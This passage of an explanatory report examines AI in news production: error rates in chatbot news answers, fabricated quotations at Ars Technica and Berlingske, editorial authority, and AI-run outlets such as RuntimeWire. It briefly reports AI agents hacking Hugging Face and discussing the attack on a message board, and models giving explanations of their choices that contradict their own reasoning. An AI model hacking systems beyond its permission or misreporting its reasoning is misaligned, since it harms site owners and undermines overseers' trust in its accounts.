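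The 16 interviewees aren't a representative sample of the profession, and most were imagining personalised news rather than describing effects they had seen. The rewriting test is firmer evidence, though it covers only 12 articles and depends on the researchers' choice of essential facts. An editor who approves the original article can't assume that every reader will see its main caveat.

### Does prediction favour what already sells?

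Critics of audience prediction argue that it pushes news towards what is already popular. A story near the top gets more clicks, the clicks raise its popularity score, and the score keeps it near the top. D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment supports the first step, and *Aftenposten*'s formula includes the other two, since popularity makes up 40 to 50 per cent of the weight. Its personalisation model learns only from articles with at least 100 clicks in the past 21 days, so it learns nothing from a story that only 60 subscribers in one village read, even if it mattered to them. Holzleitner and colleagues recall that an early Google News recommender often offered entertainment stories to people who had never read any.

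Defenders reply that editors have always watched sales and ratings. Bastian and colleagues agree that news organisations have balanced public duty against income for decades, but add that automation forces a newsroom to settle the balance in advance, whereas an editor can settle it story by story. Audience figures have also become more detailed. A print editor knew how many copies the paper had sold but not how many people had read a particular story.

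The evidence on recommenders partly supports their defenders. In the *Aftenposten* test, personalisation spread reading across more subjects and articles and reduced the bias towards popular articles. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) found that readers clicked on a more diverse mix after their newspaper introduced a recommender with editorial values, though it compared two different months, so differences in the news may explain part of the change. Optimising for clicks isn't always good business either. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a Japanese news app where weak articles often drew many clicks but few readers finished them. When the app limited its recommendations to high-quality articles in a test, both clicks and sales rose.

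All of these studies measure which finished stories reach readers. The evidence for the critics' larger claim, that prediction changes which stories newsrooms cover, is much thinner. This could happen through tools like the *Daily Mail*'s, which use past performance and live social media trends to suggest what journalists might add to their articles. Henriksson reports that the paper's social media teams use another of its tools to make more than 300 posts a day, but gives no figures on whether the paper's choice of subjects has changed.

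## How often does AI get the news wrong, and do editors catch it?

Recent tests have found faults in between 4 and 76 per cent of AI answers about the news, depending on the tool, the question and, above all, what the testers counted as a fault. Human review stops some of these errors, but newsrooms with experienced editors have still published invented quotations and people.

### Kinds of error

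An AI text can match its source and still be false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, whether a text matches its source, from factuality, whether it is true. Checking a draft against its source, as with the Aldbrook brief, tests only its faithfulness.

Many documented examples of AI news errors come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of public chatbots by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the chatbot Perplexity gave three quotations. Two were not in the articles it cited, and the third misquoted the union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions" when she had said "savage pay cuts". In another answer, ChatGPT quoted a remark by one of Volodymyr Zelensky's ministers correctly but attributed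 it to Zelensky.

The *New York Times* published an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases. Tobitt also describes how the *Mississippi Free Press* ran an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. *Vice*, *Forbes* and others quoted an art therapist who turned out to be AI-generated, as Waugh (2026) reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*.

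Lost context is harder to spot. In the broadcasters' test, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". Gemini cited a satirical Radio France sketch as evidence on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. *Maschinensprache versus Journalismus?!* (Jeorgakopulos, 2026) lists irony and sarcasm among the things chatbots often misread.

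Outdated facts are common because a search can return old pages along with new ones. In late May 2025, several weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, even though Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

Chatbots can understand a question in one language and still get the answer wrong because they rely on sources in another. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in Hindi about Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7 per cent, but the chatbots answered from English sources that gave 10 to 12 per cent.

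Bias is the hardest error to see in a single text, so an editor who approves one article at a time would be unlikely to notice that a model tends to lean one way. *NewsBench* judged between 17 and 30 per cent of four models' answers on political subjects to be one-sided. Among the answers with a clear lean, those from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT leaned left about 5 to 15 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right about 4 times as often as left. *NewsBench* accepts that people can reasonably disagree with its rules for neutrality, and its figures don't show whether the models picked up the slant from their training texts or their search results.

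### The broadcasters' test

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent had significant problems with the quotation.

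The 45 per cent figure is easy to misread because it includes answers with correct facts but useless links. Gemini also raised it, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Without Gemini, the overall share drops to about 34 per cent.

These were public assistants, not newsroom tools. They had to find their own sources on the web, a step that a journalist who pastes in a press release has already done. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want stricter rules for AI companies. Still, their examples are specific enough for anyone to check. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent half a year later, even though the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

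The EBU still used the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable rules on AI companies in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Two tests of newer models had appeared by then.

### Newer models

Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reports, in six languages, over 14 days in February 2026. The chatbots answered 88.1 per cent correctly, with scores ranging from 69.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate than the others. The average for Hindi was 79 per cent, about ten points below the next-lowest language.

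Multiple-choice tests overstate how accurate chatbots are in practice, because a reporter who asks for a figure doesn't supply five options. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 per cent. Mistakes in the question reduced accuracy even more. Models that scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent when the question contained a subtle false detail, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. A reporter who misremembers a number and asks about it could therefore get a long explanation of something that never happened.

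*NewsBench* asked four models with web search 3,135 questions on political subjects, split each answer into individual claims and had an AI program check each claim.

| Model (May 2026) | Claims per answer | Share of claims that were false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
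| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

The last two columns look very different because small risks add up. If e is the chance that a claim is false, n is the number of claims and the errors are independent, then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If errors were independent and each claim had a 95.7 per cent chance of being correct, a Claude answer with 17 claims would have a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.957^17) of containing at least one false claim. The real figure is lower because false claims tend to bunch together in the same answers. A publisher that advertises "96 per cent accuracy" may mean that 96 per cent of claims are correct or that 96 per cent of articles contain no false claims, which is a much higher standard.

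The checking program ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also ranked as the most accurate of the four models. A checker built on another company's model might have ranked them differently. The program also labeled claims false more readily than human experts did, so the error rates are probably somewhat too high. Newer models have come out since.

The two tests also ranked companies differently. Grok 4 came second in the February test, but its successor came last in *NewsBench*. GPT-5 came fifth in the February test, and GPT-5.5 came first in *NewsBench*. Both the models and the task had changed, with the February test requiring models to find one fact and *NewsBench* requiring a long answer without errors. Neither ranking shows which model would best summarise a council meeting for a newsroom.

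A smaller study comes closer to newsroom work. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three tools up to 300 news articles, court papers and academic papers about the proposed American ban on TikTok, and asked questions that a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for Google's NotebookLM, which links its answers to passages in the documents.

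The gap between the tools could be due to chance, because there were so few answers and only one person rated them. The kinds of errors are more informative. The models made up some quotations, but they mostly got names and numbers right and made their mistakes in the text around them. They presented a senator's opinion as fact and gave a court filing an intended audience that nobody had mentioned. ChatGPT explained the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which was not in the document it cited. These tests date from July and August 2025, and today's models may well make fewer such errors.

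### Three newsrooms that published AI errors

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had apparently attacked a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh, in a blog post after he rejected its code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* showed that the story attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there, including one about "the boundary between human intent and machine output".

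Benj Edwards, one of the two authors, took the blame. By his account, reported in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working from bed with a fever and tried to extract Shambaugh's quotes with an experimental AI tool. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's exact words. He said the other author had no part in the error.

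A search of Shambaugh's public blog for one of the quotes would have found nothing, but it was Shambaugh himself who pointed out that he had never said them. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised on 15 February and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Ars Technica already had a written rule against publishing unlabelled AI material, but Edwards said he didn't know he was breaking it.

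Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet-point summaries at the top of its articles in January 2025. By the end of March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by Roush (2025) in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. When Bloomberg broke the news of President Trump's car tariffs, the article had the timing right, but the summary gave the wrong date for a broader round of tariffs.

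Bloomberg added correction notices and kept the summaries. Its experts evaluate them to improve the model, according to Communications of the ACM's *Bloomberg’s Use of AI Summaries for Articles Leads to Numerous Corrections*. The company said that 99 per cent of the summaries met its editorial standards, according to Slashdot's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025). If the 36 known errors were the other 1 per cent, Bloomberg had published about 3,600 summaries by then, or more if some errors went uncorrected. That failure rate meant a public correction every two or three days.

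The Danish daily *Berlingske* had a more serious failure in May 2026. An article about an official economic report on protecting drinking water contained invented quotations, passages and people, according to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026). The newspaper blamed the incorrect use of an AI tool and sent the journalist home. An outside consultant checked the journalist's other articles since January and found no similar errors, though four contained small mistakes unrelated to AI. *Berlingske* apologised and let the journalist return in June.

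### Why reviewers miss errors

Text is harder to check for someone who didn't write it. A reporter who wrote the sentence about the flood wall remembers which document it came from, but an editor who receives it from a model has to find the document first. Hagar and colleagues add that unsupported interpretation is harder to notice than a wrong name or date, because it sounds plausible and fits the story the reader expects. Jeorgakopulos also warns that journalists may come to rely completely on AI answers and stop consulting the original sources.

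Editing can also take up the time that checking needs. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, yet 26 of its quotations did not hold up (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). A book gets far more editing than a news story, but tracked changes only show that people worked on the sentences, and a made-up quotation can be well written.

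Automation bias gets stronger as the tools improve. Suzgun and colleagues point out that a system that fails 5 per cent of the time invites more reliance than one that fails 30 per cent of the time. If 4 per cent of drafts contain an error, an editor reads 24 clean ones for every faulty one and quickly gets used to finding nothing. Links to sources can also lead editors to rely on a tool too much. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant connection between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. In *NewsBench*, Claude cited the best sources but had a false claim in 41 per cent of its answers.

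Even trained fact-checkers disagree about what counts as an error. For *NewsBench*, specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Senior fact-checkers then rechecked more than 200 claims that the AI program had marked as false and the specialists had accepted. In 60 per cent of cases, the program was right or the claim was at least doubtful. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The specialists missed errors like this even though they were not working to a newspaper's deadline. The 60 per cent covers only claims that the program had flagged, so it is not the share of all errors that people miss.

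Some newsrooms leave almost no time for checking. The business site Quartz gets most of its stories from one AI-assisted reporter who writes more than 50 a day (Waugh, 2026, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*). In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story to choose the subject, instruct the AI, read the draft and publish it. Checking the twelve claims in the short Aldbrook brief, at a minute each, would take twelve minutes.

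### Counting the errors that get through

A newsroom can estimate how many errors it will publish from three numbers:

published errors = items × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a publisher produces 200 AI-drafted items a day, 4 per cent of them contain an error, and editors catch 75 per cent of the faulty ones. It then publishes 200 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 2 errors a day. If it doubles its output to 400 items with the same editors, they have half as long for each item. If they then catch only 50 per cent of the faulty ones, it publishes 400 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 8 errors a day, four times as many, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

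To get back to 2 errors a day at the higher volume, the editors would have to catch 87.5 per cent of faulty items, or the AI's error rate would have to fall to 1 per cent. A better model can therefore let a newsroom publish more without publishing more errors, but only if editors don't check less carefully because the model is better.

The error rate in the formula must be the rate per item, not per claim. If 1 per cent of claims are wrong and each item contains twelve, about 11 per cent of items contain an error. If a newsroom produces 200 items a day and editors catch 75 per cent of those with errors, it publishes nearly 6 items with errors a day. Putting 1 per cent into the formula would wrongly give 0.5.

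The share of errors that editors catch is the hardest number to find, because a newsroom sees only the errors that somebody notices. One way to estimate it is to have two editors check the same batch separately. If the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, then the second found half of the first's errors. She therefore probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 40 and the first editor's share at 75 per cent. Together they found 35, so about 5 got past both. The true number missed is probably higher, because the method assumes that the editors miss errors independently, and plausible inventions tend to fool everyone.

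### Does AI make fewer mistakes than people?

Supporters of automation often argue that it makes fewer errors than people do. There is some support for this in template systems, as the Associated Press reported a much lower error rate for its automated earnings stories than for handwritten ones. For language models, the broadcasters, Suzgun and colleagues, *NewsBench* and Hagar and colleagues all tested AI answers without checking human work in the same way, so their results don't show whether the models make fewer errors than people.

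The four flawed articles at *Berlingske* show that human journalists make mistakes too, but the count means little unless we know how many articles the consultant read. GPT-5.5 got about one claim in 118 wrong in *NewsBench*, and a tired reporter on deadline might do worse. Testing this would require the same checkers to review human and AI stories on the same subjects without knowing which were which.

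A lower error rate would not settle the question either, because AI and reporters make different kinds of errors. A reporter may misspell a name or copy a figure from the wrong line, but one who invents a person usually means to deceive. A language model can invent a person in any draft through ordinary malfunction. Different models can also make the same error. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong answers to Hindi questions in the models of all four companies they tested, so several newspapers could publish the same mistake on the same day and seem to confirm one another.

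### Safeguards with measured effects

Giving a model access to current sources makes the biggest difference. In a comparison separate from their main test, Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered 89 to 97 per cent of questions correctly with web search, but only 51 to 61 per cent without it. In the main test, more than 70 per cent of errors arose because a chatbot found the wrong source or none. This supports giving the model the source text directly, so that it doesn't have to search.

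False details in a question badly misled the same chatbots, so a journalist's wording matters too. "How many homes did the flood damage?" is safer than "Why did the flood damage 58 homes?" Telling the model to be careful helps much less than one might hope. *NewsBench* instructed all four models to answer accurately and to say when they were uncertain, yet they still made false claims in 9 to 43 per cent of answers. Assistants also rarely decline to answer. The broadcasters counted 17 refusals to 3,113 questions.

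Tools that link each statement to a passage may reduce errors, as the NotebookLM result suggests, but the evidence is limited and the links help only if someone opens them. A second AI program can also pick out claims for a person to recheck. The *NewsBench* checker found real problems that specialists had let through, but it also raised false alarms that an editor would have to spend time on. A checker from another company isn't fully independent, because models from different companies can miss the same errors.

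Ordinary software can check quotations more simply, by searching the source for the exact words and holding the story if they aren't there. This would have stopped the Ars Technica sentences and all three Birmingham quotations. It would not have caught the remark credited to Zelensky, because the words were real. It also doesn't work on translated quotations, which a person has to check against the original.

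## Who makes the editorial decisions when AI does part of the work?

A program that searches for exact quotations can catch an invented one, but it can't determine whether a reporter should have rung somebody else. That takes editorial judgement, which means deciding what is news, whom to ask, what to leave out and when to publish. In the fictional town of Aldbrook, an editor first decides whether the council's vote on repairs deserves a story, and whether to ring people from the 85 flooded homes as well as the mayor. She then chooses which facts to leave out of a short report, and whether to publish tonight or wait until the regional government confirms how much it will pay.

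Sorrentino and colleagues divide editorial authority into three parts: the right to make editorial decisions, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the result. When AI does some of the work, a person can have some of these without the others. An editor who approves nearly everything a model drafts still has the right to decide and still answers for mistakes, but she is vouching for facts she did not select.

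### Dutch and Norwegian newsrooms

*On Controlled Change*, by Tomás Dodds and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in the Netherlands. It examines how journalists bring AI into their routines without losing professional authority, the influence that rests on their expertise, their ethical standards and their role in deciding what reaches the public. The interviewees said they wrote guidelines that apply their ethical codes to AI and revised them as the technology changed, tried out tools to see whether they needed them, and kept track of what the tools did badly. Dodds and his colleagues call this "controlled change" and conclude that journalists' authority is adapting to AI and isn't necessarily eroding.

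Interviews show how journalists describe their own conduct, and the researchers did not compare the answers with published work. A journalist who had begun to rely on a model without noticing would probably also report being in control.

The Norwegian election study comes closer to such a comparison because it followed plans through to their results. Over ten months, Reisjå and Løvlie interviewed the AI managers of NRK, TV2, *VG* and *Dagbladet* twice each and, after the vote, five journalists who had worked on the outlets' party quizzes. They chose an election because newsrooms are especially careful then, so mistakes that slip through would probably slip through in ordinary weeks too. Reisjå was on leave from NRK and had once worked for *VG*, which helped her get access but, the researchers acknowledge, also risked bias.

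Some of the findings look like controlled change. In January the managers at TV2, *VG* and *Dagbladet* expected chatbots to replace the party quizzes. Two of these outlets had run popular chatbots during the 2024 American election, and *VG*'s had answered about 100,000 questions. By the end of the summer all four organisations had dropped their plans for AI quizzes. The answers weren't accurate enough for a contest with 22 parties, and test users preferred picking from a list to typing out their views.

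NRK and TV2 also hired outside companies to build software that would check politicians' claims during live debates. The software failed at the first of the four decisions. NRK's manager explained that a debate contains perhaps 300 claims, about three of which are worth checking, and the software couldn't tell which three. Both broadcasters gave up on using it in their election programmes.

The quizzes themselves seem to have been less tightly controlled. Users completed NRK's 2.9 million times, *VG*'s 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. The quiz makers at TV2, *VG* and *Dagbladet* had never made one before and had little experience of political journalism. TV2 gave the job to a student intern because its experienced political reporters were busy. An economics journalist caught the slanted phrase "working capital" in her quiz, but other errors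 got through.

Reisjå and Løvlie write that the catch depended on the economics journalist having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting the advice, and TV2 still employing somebody who knew the argument over the wealth tax. Heavy use of AI could weaken all three conditions. They call this a "Catch-22" because newsrooms need experienced journalists to notice AI's mistakes, but AI takes over the work through which journalists gain experience. Ten months is too short to show whether skills have declined, so this is still a prediction, though a plausible one.

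Both studies rest on 13 interviews in a small, rich country, and their results conflict less than they appear to. Managers had and used real control over whether to launch a chatbot, but they had much less control over what a busy quiz maker accepted from a model. Even the quiz makers didn't always know how their colleagues worked. *Dagbladet*'s quiz maker could not say whether the person who checked his quiz had also used AI, so a model might have been used to check its own output.

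In a review of 209 publications from 1955 to 2025, Sorrentino and colleagues suggest how judgement can move to a model without anyone deciding that it should. They point to automation bias, the model's fluent house style, people's habit of treating a chatbot like a colleague, and the model's presence inside software they already use. This account fits the TV2 case well, but the researchers developed their framework as they read and accept that others might have organised the same material differently. They also leave open how often authority shifts in this way.

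### Is AI only a tool?

Several of the Norwegian journalists and managers saw AI as another tool. *VG*'s manager compared it to Excel, and *Dagbladet*'s quiz maker compared it to using Google and phoning people. The TV2 intern called it "a kind of complicated search engine" and was sure it had not influenced her quiz.

A reporter chooses which figures to add up in a spreadsheet and whom to call on the telephone, but software that writes a draft or ranks a list makes some of these choices for her. How many it makes depends on the editorial decision involved.

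| Decision | What the software supplies | What is already settled when the editor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| What is news | A ranked list of three items from the Aldbrook council meeting | The fate of every item that isn't on the list |
| Whom to ask | A draft based on the council's press release | The council is the only source, unless someone starts ringing round |
| What to leave out | A summary in 60 words | Almost everything, because the summary doesn't show what is missing |
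| When to publish | A finished text | Nothing, as long as a person has to release it |

An editor who gets a ranked list chooses among the items on it. She can ask the software for more, as she could ask a reporter who had sat through the meeting, but she will do so only if she suspects that something is missing.

An AI draft makes it easier to skip another phone call, because the text already looks complete. Some publishers decide who makes the editorial decisions when they design the process. The newspaper group Mediahuis is testing a chain of AI agents for routine news, according to Aspen Digital. One scans feeds from parliament, another drafts the story, and others check facts and legal risks before a human editor makes the final decision. Mediahuis assigns no reporter to these stories, which frees its staff for investigations and long features, but means that the editor can reject a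 story and not send its reporter back to question a minister.

An editor who approves AI summaries has the least control over what they leave out. A summary can omit the fact that Aldbrook's council has no contractor and still be correct in every sentence. In Yu and colleagues' rewriting test, AI versions of articles kept only about three quarters of the essential facts, which suggests that such omissions are common. An editor who reads the original can restore the missing fact, but reading it takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

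A person still decides when to publish wherever stories have to be published manually. But waiting is riskier once a text is finished, since the editor knows that a rival may have one too.

Those who call AI a tool can fairly point out that journalists have always worked with material somebody else selected. Search engines rank their results, news agencies choose which events to cover, and press officers decide what goes into a press release. AI can also widen a journalist's choices. *Dagbladet*'s quiz maker asked it whether his selection of topics had blind spots, which makes sense when a journalist already has his own selection to compare. But he also used it to place the parties on a scale, and that placement is a central part of what such a quiz tells voters. He was the only quiz maker to admit that he didn't know whether AI had affected the result.

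*VG* required its journalists to run every new idea past an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. The journalists still came up with the ideas, but their first feedback came from a model, and discouraging feedback could lead a journalist to drop an idea that a colleague would have liked. A reporter who first talks the idea over with a colleague, or writes down her own list of questions, at least has something to compare with the model's answer.

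### RuntimeWire

At the extreme, some outlets have AI agents do nearly everything. One is RuntimeWire, a technology news outlet created by Ryan Merket, an entrepreneur who has spent two decades in start-ups. According to an August 2026 article in WIRED, Merket's agents search court databases, company filings, web forums, social media and other news outlets for stories. They then draft, edit and fact-check the articles, make the pictures and promote the results. The outlet also produces translations, a daily podcast and videos with artificial voices. By then it had published nearly 2,000 stories since May, about 20 a day.

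Merket usually reads a story before it appears, but if the agents rate its legal risk as low, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. He told Kahn that the system holds a story when the evidence is thin or when it can't verify an account or attribute a central fact. In advance, Merket sets the outlet's priorities and standards, designs the safeguards and decides what may be published automatically.

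Legal risk is a narrow test for deciding which stories a person should check before publication. A report on a software update can be legally harmless and still get the main point wrong, and under this rule Merket would not see the mistake until the story was published.

RuntimeWire's best-known story, which its agents published about six minutes after receiving a transcript, shows both sides of this arrangement. In August, OpenAI staff gave a surprise talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, disclosing new details of how the company's own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had discussed the attack on a message board. Merket wasn't there and learned of the talk from an OpenAI executive's post on X, as Salkever also recounts in *what if agentic ai is better at the news than humans*. RuntimeWire published more than three hours before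 WIRED, which was among the fastest outlets with reporters in the room.

Merket recognised the news, and the agents made it possible to publish quickly. Their article had a typing error below the headline and, in WIRED's view, the wrong emphasis, because it dwelt on the agents rebuilding their message board rather than on the fact that they had created one at all. WIRED had just been beaten to the story by this competitor, but its criticism is specific. What to emphasise is the kind of judgement that gets made in a fast draft before anyone has thought about it.

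Merket says he asks the companies and people in his stories for comment before publication. Six minutes leaves little time for an answer.

### Redazione Zero

The Italian outlet Redazione Zero covers general news with even less human involvement. Kahn reports that each morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system then selects the stories and writes them according to a public editorial charter. Separate AI verifiers check each article and block it if they detect a mistake. An AI editor then writes a column explaining the day's choices. The publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't choose, read or approve any story before it appears.

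Redazione Zero's charter forbids crime and court reporting, medical advice, drug dosages and anything that makes a minor identifiable. Salmeri told Kahn that the rules are strictest where his responsibility is greatest. That is sensible, since a false sentence about a suspect can ruin someone's life, but it also means that a general news outlet can't cover a minister's corruption trial. An ordinary editor can decide whether and how to cover each trial, while Salmeri has ruled them all out in advance.

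Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that readers who object to an article get a reply within 48 hours. Salmeri decides on corrections and withdrawals himself because, he says, "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct." The outlet has published four corrections, one after the system misinterpreted a fact-check.

The daily column is a more doubtful safeguard. It gives readers more explanation than most newspapers do, but when a model explains a choice, it writes a plausible account that may not match how the system made that choice. In Pavlíček and colleagues' Labor Day example, the model entered a verdict that contradicted its own reasoning.

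Other AI-run newsrooms involve a person more closely before publication. Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona posts routine summaries of other sites' feeds automatically, but its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every report on a town hall meeting. He estimates that the drafts are about 90 per cent ready. At Montreal's *Journal Métro*, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud is the only human employee and verifies each draft. Moj Kraj in Croatia produces about 100 drafts a day. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores them on neutrality and other criteria, and only 20 to 30 pass.

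### What AI-run newsrooms depend on

These outlets can cover places and subjects that no publisher would pay a reporter to follow. Moj Kraj draws on more than 2,000 sources to report on over 124 localities, many of which could hardly support their own journalist. These outlets are also cheap to run. Carrasco, who founded another AI-run outlet in March, told WIRED that it costs about $1,000 a month.

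But nearly all of their material comes from what other people have already said or published. RuntimeWire got its scoop because OpenAI chose to give a talk and stream it. If the company had kept quiet, someone would have had to persuade an employee to speak. Pete Pachal, who writes a newsletter about AI and the media, told WIRED that he expects that kind of work to remain "human-only", though he thinks agents are well suited to searching large datasets or following a live product launch.

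Outlets that rely on other people's reporting also have to credit it. Merket links to the stories he summarises. Carrasco's artificial reporters usually name their sources but don't link to them, which he says he is trying to fix. If readers stop at the summary, the newspaper that paid for the reporting loses those visits, and over time there may be less reporting for the agents to summarise.

Agents can also rely on each other's output. Diakopoulos told WIRED that in a test he ran with a colleague, AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude brought up AI-written sources 16 per cent of the time across four topics. If one outlet's agents misread a document and three other outlets summarise the story, a system that verifies claims by looking for them elsewhere will find four sources that repeat the same error.

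There is little evidence on how accurate AI-run newsrooms are. RuntimeWire had issued three corrections by August, about one for every 670 stories, but corrections cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed and the publisher accepted. The most accurate model in *NewsBench* made at least one false claim in 8.9 per cent of its answers, and at that rate about 180 of 2,000 stories would contain an error. The comparison is rough, because the test required long answers on political subjects and RuntimeWire's agents check one another's work. Abu-Fadel's article, an AI draft with a human editor, notes that Kahn's report includes no independent audit of any of these outlets.

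Human control doesn't guarantee good editorial judgement either. Merket told WIRED that his agents had found several scoops about start-ups on the companies' own websites. He withdrew the stories when the companies asked, as a favour from one founder to another, although nothing in them was wrong. Most newspaper editors would regard his decision as a serious lapse.

Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* compares the argument about RuntimeWire with an older one about blogs. The comparison is useful up to a point. Bloggers could also be quick and careless, and some later broke important stories, but they could phone people. It is unclear whether AI-run outlets will find readers. Diakopoulos doubts that they have much of an audience, and Tucson Daily Brief doesn't yet make a profit.

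### A few suppliers for many newsrooms

Redazione Zero depends on two American companies for its news selection, and much larger newsrooms are in a similar position. In the Norwegian study, NRK's quiz staff used an internal system called NRK-GPT, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and TV2 used its own tool, Valgvenn, which ran on Google's and OpenAI's. *VG* used ChatGPT, and *Dagbladet* used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All four competing national newsrooms therefore relied at least partly on OpenAI to prepare quizzes for the same election.

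Most newsrooms lack the skills to build even a headline generator, as *On Controlled Change* points out, so they turn to outside developers. This limits the control that the Dutch interviewees described. A newsroom can test a tool carefully and write good rules for it, but if the supplier changes the underlying model, the old tests no longer show how the tool will behave. The supplier can also raise its prices or refuse certain requests. A newsroom that uses OpenAI's model to help write about OpenAI also can't inspect how the model treats the company.

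Sorrentino and colleagues describe this as a second shift of authority, from news organisations to technology companies. They think the danger to a newsroom depends on its size and resources. One remedy in the research is to involve journalists in designing the tools. The review cautions that a publisher can consult its staff for show and still leave every important decision to the supplier.

### Will the news sound the same?

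Critics also worry that newsrooms using the same few models will publish increasingly similar news. Style is the easiest part of this to fix, because instructions can do much to make one newspaper's AI drafts sound different from another's. Merket can set his system to write in a "Bloomberg" or a "contrarian" tone, and Carrasco has given his artificial reporters personalities, including a City Hall correspondent who is "skeptical without being snide".

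Similar choices of subject and question would do more harm. Suppose that ten newspapers cover the Aldbrook flood wall and each editor, working alone, has a 20 per cent chance of asking why the council has no contractor. The chance that at least one of them asks is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 0.89

or 89 per cent. If all ten take their questions from the same AI list, and the list has the same 20 per cent chance of including this one, the chance that anyone asks is 20 per cent. Each newspaper is as good as before, but the public is much less likely to get the answer. The example exaggerates the difference, because editors who read the same press release don't think independently, and two newsrooms using the same model will give it different instructions.

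Direct evidence is limited because neither the Dutch nor the Norwegian researchers compared what newspapers published before and after they adopted AI. The narrower point that models share mistakes has better support, as Suzgun and colleagues found with their Hindi questions.

Newspapers were also alike before language models, because they subscribed to the same agencies and watched one another. For example, *Dagbladet*'s manager considered an election chatbot a necessity because he assumed that every competitor would have one, and after the election all four Norwegian managers were relieved that none of the others had done much with AI. But agency copy carries the agency's name, and the agency can send every subscriber a correction when it finds a mistake, which nobody does when a model leaves the same question off ten newspapers' lists.

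*Dagbladet*'s quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts wherever their answers differed. This catches errors that only one system makes, but when both gave the same wrong answer, he had no reason to check it.

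## Who answers for an error made with AI?

A publisher answers to its readers and to the courts for what it publishes, even when software wrote it. Within the company, or among the companies that supplied the text, one journalist often gets the blame. A list of invented books that two American newspapers published in May 2025 is a good case to study, because nearly everyone involved publicly explained what they had done.

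### The invented books

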